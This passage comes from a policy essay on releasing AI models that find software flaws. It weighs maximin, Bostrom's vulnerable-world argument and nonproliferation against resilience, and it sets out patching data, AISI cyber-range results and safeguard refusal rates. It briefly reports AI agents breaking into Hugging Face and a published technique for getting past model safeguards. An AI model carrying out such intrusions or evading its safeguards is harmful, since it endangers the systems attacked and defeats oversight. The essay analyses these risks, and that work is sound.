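The case for a limit is stronger when the developer cannot estimate the risk at all. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers regulators who can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Sunstein doubts that anyone has good grounds for putting the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years at 10% rather than 60%.

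The maximin rule is one way to decide without probabilities. Someone following it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds has good reason to choose B.

Gardiner recommends maximin only under three conditions, which he borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes that "one can hardly accept." Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Jeroen Hopster, who writes about precaution in climate policy, would likewise reserve maximin for realistic threats when cost-benefit analysis yields no answer.

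A decision about releasing a dangerous model may involve unknown odds and an unacceptable worst case. The condition about gains is harder to meet because, as Sunstein points out, eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. It is easier to meet when a developer is choosing between open weights and hosted access. In the worked example, hosting keeps 60 of the 80 units, so the developer gives up fairly little to avoid the worst outcome. Maximin reasoning therefore supports restricted access more strongly than it supports a ban.

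Sunstein also shows that maximin can lead to very bad decisions. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires banning it. A society that followed the rule everywhere could spend so much on preventing one unlikely catastrophe that it had nothing left to address harms with a 90% chance of occurring. He adds that complete ignorance is rare, since regulators can often at least put a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%. He still thinks strong protection is reasonable when the probabilities are unknown, the possible catastrophe is real and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

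Sunstein finds one rule closest to common sense, which is to raise average welfare as far as possible provided that nobody falls below a decent minimum. This rule is much like a ceiling, because it sets a limit first and maximises afterwards. He cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which most participants chose it as their principle for distributing goods. The participants were deciding how to share goods, so we can't infer from their answers what chance of catastrophe they would tolerate.

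How long a restriction should last depends on why the developer focuses on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons. Some people assume unfavourable probabilities because they lack precise ones, while others give extra weight to bad outcomes however likely they are. A developer with only the first reason should lift the restriction once good evidence shows that the risk is low, but one with the second may keep withholding a model even after measuring the risk exactly.

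### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect that some technology will eventually need a strict limit. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

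Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban physics research, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and then others would do the same. The world avoided this only because nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

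Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from preparing terrible crimes, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

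The argument matters for release because each new user raises the chance that a capability reaches someone in the undeterrable group. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. At exactly one in a million, 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person. A million users would have a 63% chance, and ten million would include about ten of them on average. The threat of punishment would not stop these people, since they do not mind being caught. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers need not own the machines, and hosted access applies the same idea to AI.

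A model that helped anyone build a pandemic virus would fit the hypothesis well. A model that finds software flaws fits less clearly, because an attack on one hospital falls far below Bostrom's threshold. He allows, though, that smaller attacks could add up to devastation if they were easy enough for many people to carry out. Bostrom puts hostile states in a separate category, where the danger comes from powerful actors with an incentive to strike first, and keeping a model from the public does little to change that incentive.

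Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The protection he describes would be drastic. In one scenario, everybody wears a device that sends video and sound to monitoring stations. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. He mostly sets aside the arguments against such surveillance, but says that a full judgement would have to include them. A utilitarian could accept the whole hypothesis and just use a higher probability of catastrophe. The hypothesis supports a hard limit only if people can't be trusted to estimate that probability case by case.

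### Nonproliferation or resilience

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a three-part national strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans. The first part is deterrence, in which states discourage each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. The three writers call this version of nuclear deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The second part is competitiveness, in which states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. The third is nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors such as terrorists and makes access to it conditional on controlling threats.

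The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), describes how they would do this. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of models that criminals could misuse, and technical safeguards would make models less helpful to attackers. Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a novel bioweapon, that some people would try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions, but she rejects the conclusion that governments should try to prevent the spread of these abilities indefinitely.

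Her main reason is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. The most advanced model may cost more each year, so a government can find its developer by looking for enormous computing clusters. But once a model can help a novice attack a power grid, others can soon reproduce that ability at far lower cost. Toner thinks a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which bombs need less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. Enforcement would become both more intrusive and less effective.

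Toner would use the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer," a period in which society prepares for what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of power grids and hospitals, pay for new defensive tools and plan for recovery. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

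Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a related case for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, nonproliferation fails everywhere at once, and the damage is worse in a society that has relied on it. They also note that earlier tools for automatically finding software flaws have outperformed humans for years and are free to download, and that defenders have benefited from them because they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could bring down major websites in the internet's early years, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

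How much resilience can achieve depends on how long the buffer lasts. Toner's example suggests years, but Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. That is very little time for a hospital system. WannaCry caught many English hospitals unprepared even after weeks of warning. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, and she is pessimistic about the world's chances if several new threats arrive at once. She therefore supports limited efforts to delay the spread of an ability, such as keeping new models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent.

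This leaves less disagreement than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. A ceiling on added risk can accommodate such a delay, because each new release adds less danger as comparable models spread, until the ceiling no longer forbids it. A permanent ban would not adjust in this way and would need the ever stricter enforcement that Toner describes. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has a political weakness, because it requires many agencies and organisations to act together, while a government can restrict a handful of AI companies by itself.

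### Risks on every side

A more basic problem with absolute priority than enforcement is that almost every choice carries some risk. Clarke's chapter in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* gives the example of a country running short of energy. Nuclear plants could have accidents, fossil fuels would worsen climate change, and asking people to use less power could cause social unrest. A rule against any serious risk forbids all three, so it can't help the government choose.

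People often miss this contradiction because they apply the rule to one option at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Clarke cites an estimate that the switch caused 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of the year, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. Someone who considers only how criminals could use a flaw-finding model can make the same mistake and overlook the hospital whose flaw goes unrepaired.

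A ceiling avoids some of this difficulty, but only if it applies to the risk that a release adds rather than to the total risk. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is 0.5% without a new model and 0.3% with it, because defenders benefit more than attackers. A ceiling of 0.1% on the total risk would forbid both releasing and withholding the model. A ceiling on added risk would allow the release, because it lowers the risk. Security-first reasoning can therefore favour broad access if the evidence shows a net gain for defenders.

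Someone must also choose the threshold. Clarke calls this a "Goldilocks strategy," since a threshold that is too high ignores threats people care about and one that is too low brings back the paralysis. When the risks are uncertain, there is usually no reliable way to know in advance which threshold is right. In the worked example, raising the ceiling from 0.1% to 0.13% would allow hosted access at a full-release risk of 0.5% and recover all 47.5 units, but nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack to within 0.03 percentage points. A presumption against release would avoid this false precision but give more discretion to whoever judges the evidence.

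### Whose security, and who decides

"Security" can mean the safety of the people or the power of the state, and the two can conflict. An intelligence agency that spies through an unknown software flaw has a reason to leave it unrepaired, even if hospitals run the same software. Two days after the WannaCry attack began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that it used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. A government could reserve a flaw-finding model for its spies and call this a security measure, even though it left its citizens' computers less safe.

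Calling something a security threat can also remove it from ordinary debate. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School of security studies, named this process securitization. A leader declares that something threatens a community's survival, and if the audience accepts the claim, the leader can take emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government treated encryption software as a danger. It restricted exports, proposed building in secret access for itself, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

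In *The morality of security*, Floyd (2019) adapts the ethics of war to set out when emergency measures are justified. There must be a real existential threat, and whatever the measures protect must deserve protection. An agency defending only its own access to other people's computers would struggle to meet the second condition. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, Floyd (2024) adds that emergency measures become a duty only after less harmful alternatives have been tried and failed. For AI, those alternatives could include vetting, monitoring and faster patching.

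That last requirement fits open weights poorly, because a government cannot recall them if the milder measures fail. But Floyd's requirement concerns when a state must act, so it allows a state to act earlier if her other conditions hold.

Nathalie Rataj objects that Floyd's theory depends on knowing whether a threat is real, even though judgements about an opponent's abilities and intentions are highly uncertain. Laboratory tests can show whether a model builds working exploits, but not whether a hostile state intends to use them or already has something better. Officials may also keep the relevant intelligence secret, so the public has to take their word for it.

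Floyd's theory also covers how emergency measures should end. A government that restricts a model could say in advance what would lift the restriction, such as tests showing that hospitals have repaired the flaws the model can find, or the release of equally capable models that anyone can download. It could also let the restriction expire on a fixed date unless officials present new evidence for keeping it.

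## The argument that broad access speeds repair and productivity

In the worked example, a flaw-finding model brought 40 units of welfare through faster software repair and 100 through ordinary uses such as writing and programming. People who want broad access to such models argue that both benefits are large in real life. They say that models find flaws faster than people can, maintainers then confirm and repair them, and users install the patches before attackers strike. In their view, more flaws get repaired when more defenders have the model, and broad access also raises output in work unrelated to security.

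The part of the chain about repair works like a multiplication:

flaws closed in time = flaws found × share patched × share of patches installed before an attack

Suppose people find 1,000 flaws a year in a group of programs, maintainers patch half of them, and users install 60% of the patches in time. That closes 300 flaws. A model that raises the number found to 10,000 would close 3,000 if both shares stayed the same. But if the maintainers can't produce more than 500 patches a year, the share patched falls to 5% and the total is still 300. The model would then help only by letting them pick the 500 most dangerous flaws to patch.

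### How many flaws the models find

Most of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

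The totals have since grown. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing for April to July. Its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical. Anthropic called this an undercount because only some partners had answered its survey. The figures cover verified flaws, whether or not anyone had repaired them.

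These are a company's figures about its own product, but public records support the general claim. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the number of flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the increase wasn't limited to trivial bugs.

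The increase was only about 40%, and statistically less certain, when Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China. That comparison ends in May 2026, before most of the effect had appeared. Firms outside China could also use publicly available American models, which may have narrowed the gap. For release decisions, the benefit of wider access to a restricted model is only what the model adds to the tools defenders already have.

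Those tools were already good. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence from more than 50,000 sources and found that AI agents could discover, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help by October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do and criticising Anthropic for withholding details. On a US government test that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, but the test measures how well models build exploits, not how well they find flaws. Schneier's complaint about details is harder to answer, because although Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking most of its total.

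### From a finding to a patch

A finding is only a claim that code has a flaw. Someone has to reproduce the problem, check whether anyone has already reported it, and judge how serious it is. The maintainers then have to write and test a patch that doesn't break anything else.

Anthropic hired six security firms to check the model's findings in open-source projects. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved such a high rating. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the company's 22 May count to a security mailing list. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, including 75 of the 530 reported as high or critical.

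Anthropic gave three reasons. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days to prepare a fix before the finder publishes the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the company may have missed patches. Many maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, and several asked Anthropic to send them more slowly because they needed time to design patches. The company concluded that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than how fast they can find them.

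By autumn the first excuse no longer covered the reports from spring. The dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for open-source software:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
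| Reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Some of those reports may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check. Checking is also a bottleneck. Anthropic said in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

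Critics quote a much lower repair rate. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides this by all 37,966 findings to get a rate of about 0.6%. The 12% figure is a better measure of how maintainers are coping, because most of those findings had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. Garrity's comparison measures the share of the models' findings that have led to a repair so far, which is under 2% even with Anthropic's count of 629 patches.

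Garrity also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so the increase is not evidence for Garrity's conclusion that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The repeats were a different problem, because maintainers had already received many of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. The company counted 3,225 after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

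Maintainers and reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had considered by early November, he decided 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and left nine undecided. Anthropic says its outside firms confirm 94% of the findings they review. The rates may differ partly because the firms count a finding as real even if the maintainer would never fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Curl's results can't establish an error rate for other projects, but each mistaken report still took up a maintainer's time. The Atlantic Council notes that the number of security reports to curl had already doubled within a year.

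*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the effect of such an overload as a queue. A project that receives 15 valid reports a month and can fix 20 keeps up. If it receives 60, its backlog grows by 40 every month, and finding flaws faster only makes the queue longer. According to the paper, overloaded teams also become worse at sorting reports. In its simulations, faster discovery was not enough to protect a company unless it also repaired flaws faster or exposed fewer systems to attack.

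### Who can repair quickly

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repaired flaws almost as fast as the models found them. Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In all of April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

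Mozilla could do this because its engineers had built a system that ran the model on one file after another, made it prove each bug with a test, removed duplicates and tracked every repair. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla cautions that a high rating doesn't mean an attacker could take over the browser with that bug alone, because an attacker usually has to break through more than one of Firefox's layers of protection. The 271 repairs therefore prevented fewer than 271 possible break-ins, but they removed bugs that attackers could have combined to break in.

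Other companies repaired their own code quickly even with a weaker model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times the 629 open-source patches Anthropic had recorded by November. The flaws may have differed in severity and difficulty, but Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

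Mosk also found no sign that large software vendors slowed down. They fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' discoveries to vendors, at least as fast as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But Mosk could measure only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. The 13 Glasswing firms together disclosed roughly 470 extra flaws a month, while the partners as a group had found over 10,000 serious ones in the first few weeks. Some of the difference may be a backlog that outsiders can't see, and some may be flaws in online services, which companies can fix on their own servers without publishing anything.

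AI might remove the bottleneck by writing the patches as well. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many partners already use Mythos Preview for this. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks, but argues that writing the code was never the expensive part. Someone still has to work out what else the change might break, adapt it to older versions that customers use, schedule a release and get customers to upgrade. The article acknowledges that this is an argument and not a measurement, since its author knows of no published breakdown of repair costs. If writing patches turns out to be most of the cost, broader access to the models would relieve the shortage. AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News points out, so maintainers have to review them before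 accepting them.

### Whether users install the patches in time

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers patched the library, but device makers also have to build the new version into their products, and owners have to install it.

This last step is slow even for ordinary office computers. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. *After Cheap Discovery* reports that between 60% and 70% of the flaws attackers are known to be using remain unfixed after seven days, in both well-run and badly run organisations.

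Updates are also harder to install in hospitals and industrial plants, since a water works can't stop its pumps whenever a supplier publishes one and a hospital can't restart a monitor attached to a patient. Operators may also have to find every affected copy first, as hospitals did with the Java flaw. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical vulnerabilities, did find that healthcare and telecommunications fix them faster than other sectors, presumably because regulators push them to. But the median time to fix a critical flaw in that study was 1,668 days, more than four and a half years, so even the faster sectors may be slow.

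Attack records are a more direct test of whether defenders are ahead of attackers. Mosk found that attackers exploited a smaller share of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%. The share that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70%. Mosk concludes that defenders were probably finding flaws before attackers did.

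But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 14 of the 1,000 flaws a firm discloses, and the firm then discloses another 1,000 that no attacker exploits, the exploited share halves but the firm's customers suffer just as many attacks. Mosk's result is good evidence that publishing more flaws did not cause more attacks, which had been a serious worry, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Lbath and colleagues found that, across all public records, disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack did not noticeably change.

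In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology and financial organisations signed an open letter warning that defenders might soon run out of time. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, refers to a "limited window" and predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. It names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports that the letter followed several breaches involving advanced models, including one in July in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

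Some signatories sell the tools that the letter recommends, so they stand to gain if readers see the problem as urgent. But besides wider access, the signatories ask governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide funding, training and hands-on help. Where an operator can't patch a system without interrupting a service, they recommend protecting the system in some other way. The operator might disconnect it from the internet, for instance. If the window really is only months long and patches take half a year to reach most machines, such measures will protect many hospitals sooner than patches will.

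### More defenders than attackers

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, makes one of the fullest cases for broad access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026). He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they ship it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into any organisation it chooses, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. Saxe would make the strongest cyber abilities widely available through hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, because attackers are unlikely to rely on a monitored service.

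The advantage of having many defenders depends on whether they can share their work. When one company repairs an open-source library, everyone who installs the new version benefits. But a bank's security team doesn't protect a hospital's old scheduling system, and an attacker needs only one weak target. Ten thousand defenders with the same model can also find the same flaw and send duplicate reports to the single volunteer who maintains the software.

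The argument is strongest for developers who control the code they are checking. If a developer catches a flaw before release, it needs no public report or patch, and no hospital has to install anything. Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for such checks, and Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as programmers make it. These checks avoid the delays caused by a shortage of maintainers and by users who are slow to install patches. They can't do much for software already running in hospitals and factories, which may stay in use for many years.

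Saxe also argued that attackers had been able to use AI for deception for several years without transforming their operations, and that the crisis supporters of restriction predicted had not arrived. That was fair on 1 July, but since then OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and hackers' agents have found and used the flaw in MONAI Label. These two incidents don't amount to a crisis, but they make the earlier lack of one less reassuring.

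The weaknesses he would most like defenders to remove include administration pages open to the internet, logins without a second check such as a code sent to a phone, outdated software and accounts with too many privileges. An organisation can fix most of these without the world's best flaw-finding model, but it needs someone with the time to do it.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, accepts that the shortage is of people to sort reports and write patches, but he treats it as a reason for access. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he argues that the real danger lies in underfunded code, which maintainers could repair with the model itself. The disagreement is partly about what the model can do for an overloaded maintainer. Access shortens the queue if the model can reliably check reports and test patches, but lengthens it if the model mostly produces more reports.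 Lbath and colleagues found that repair is the part of the work researchers have measured least, so the evidence so far is thinnest on this point.

Restricting the model also harmed outside research less than one might expect. Independent researchers, who earn rewards by finding flaws in companies' products, had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The researchers moved to software the model had not been used on, so firms without access also got some of the benefit.

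### Productivity and the cost of blocking cyber abilities

The largest benefit in the worked example came from ordinary work, and the evidence for it does not depend on hacking ability. Mosk cites three field experiments by Cui and colleagues (2026) with nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by about a quarter, and junior programmers accounted for most of the gain. Mosk also cites Demirer and colleagues (2026), who found that such gains shrink between writing code and shipping it, because people still have to do much of the work in between.

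A developer could block the model's cyber abilities and still sell it for this work. Neither study compared a model with and without such blocks, so the remaining benefit can only be estimated. Ordinary programming seldom requires a working exploit, so most of the benefit would probably remain. Suppose that 5% of the model's value to programmers comes from security work that the safeguards block, and that the safeguards wrongly refuse 2% of everything else. The blocked model then keeps 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of the value. If both figures were 10%, it would keep 81%.

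The best form of release can depend on how precise the safeguards are. In the worked example, hosted access kept only 70 of the 100 units of benefit from ordinary uses, so it was worth 60 before counting the risk of catastrophe, compared with 80 for full release. If it kept more than 90 units, it would beat full release even with no risk of catastrophe, because it also reduces small attacks. At 93 units, for example, it would be worth 83. Anthropic said in June 2026 that safeguards both strong and precise enough for a model like Mythos Preview were a major challenge and that, as far as it knew, no developer had built them.

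Safeguards hinder security work much more. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, they stopped an ordinary customer at the first request every time, according to The Hacker News. They blocked 46 of the tasks for vetted users with permission for defensive work only. Users with permission to simulate attacks met no blocks and completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

Even so, defenders can benefit from a model's cyber abilities without direct access to them. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that Claude Security had begun scanning with Mythos 5, a more capable successor. Customers submit code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't give the model other instructions. Productivity is therefore a strong reason to release a model widely but a weak reason to include its cyber abilities. Repair is a better reason to include them, though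 defenders can also get some of that benefit through a service.

### Paying for repair

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a free service that scans open-source projects, sends maintainers the model's findings without waiting for human review. Anthropic says it is for projects that are "already able to keep up" with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is sensible, but it excludes the projects with the longest queues of reports, which may include some of the most neglected code.

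Most of the help so far has gone into finding flaws. When Glasswing began, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but they don't pay the volunteer who reads the draft.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes that companies which depend on open-source software should take on more of this burden. They would run the models on the code they use, check the results and send maintainers tested patches instead of raw reports. The paper also proposes judging these programmes by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainer time. By that measure, a scan that produces 45 reports and finds six minor bugs may be worse than one that finds a single serious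 bug and provides a working repair.

In the example with 10,000 findings and 500 patches a year, doubling the findings closes no more flaws, while paying for another 500 patches raises the number closed in time from 300 to 600. An organisation like Mozilla, which already has the staff and testing system, gains more from a better model. A volunteer with hundreds of open reports would benefit more if the same money paid for a second maintainer.

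## The argument that the most dangerous attackers should set the limit

Even a well-funded repair effort takes time, and a capable attacker may exploit flaws before they are fixed. Supporters of restriction therefore first consider what the most dangerous potential users of a flaw-finding model, such as a hostile state's hackers, could do with it. They would oppose a release that gave those users too much help, however many programmers it also helped.

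The argument has four premises: the model adds real offensive power, hostile states or skilled criminals would use it, they would do damage before defenders repaired the flaws, and the loss would outweigh the ordinary benefits. All four have to be true, but a supporter of restriction doesn't have to be sure of any of them. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%, which is far above a ceiling of 0.1%. Someone who accepted three premises at 70% would have to put the other one below about 0.3% before the release could pass, so a critic needs strong evidence against at least one premise.

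### What the models did on test networks

Britain's AISI measures offensive power on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack rather than solve a single puzzle. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

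AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks. It also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial-equipment range that no model had solved before. By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
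| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

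AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research, and attack-detection software on its machines. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted one in this range. The models had to gain administrator control of the research computers, and AISI told them nothing about how to do it.

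*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models designed experiments to test their ideas about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

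AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, solving the longest tasks in the set so reliably that AISI could no longer measure their limits. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI regards these abilities as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, developers will keep producing these abilities even when they are only trying to make models better at coding.

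### How a real target differs from Zero Energy

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the December results are closer to what someone could do with a stolen copy, or with open weights of equal strength, than to what an ordinary customer could do. A customer who got around the safeguards might gain some of the same capability. In February AISI published an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of even the best-defended AI systems.

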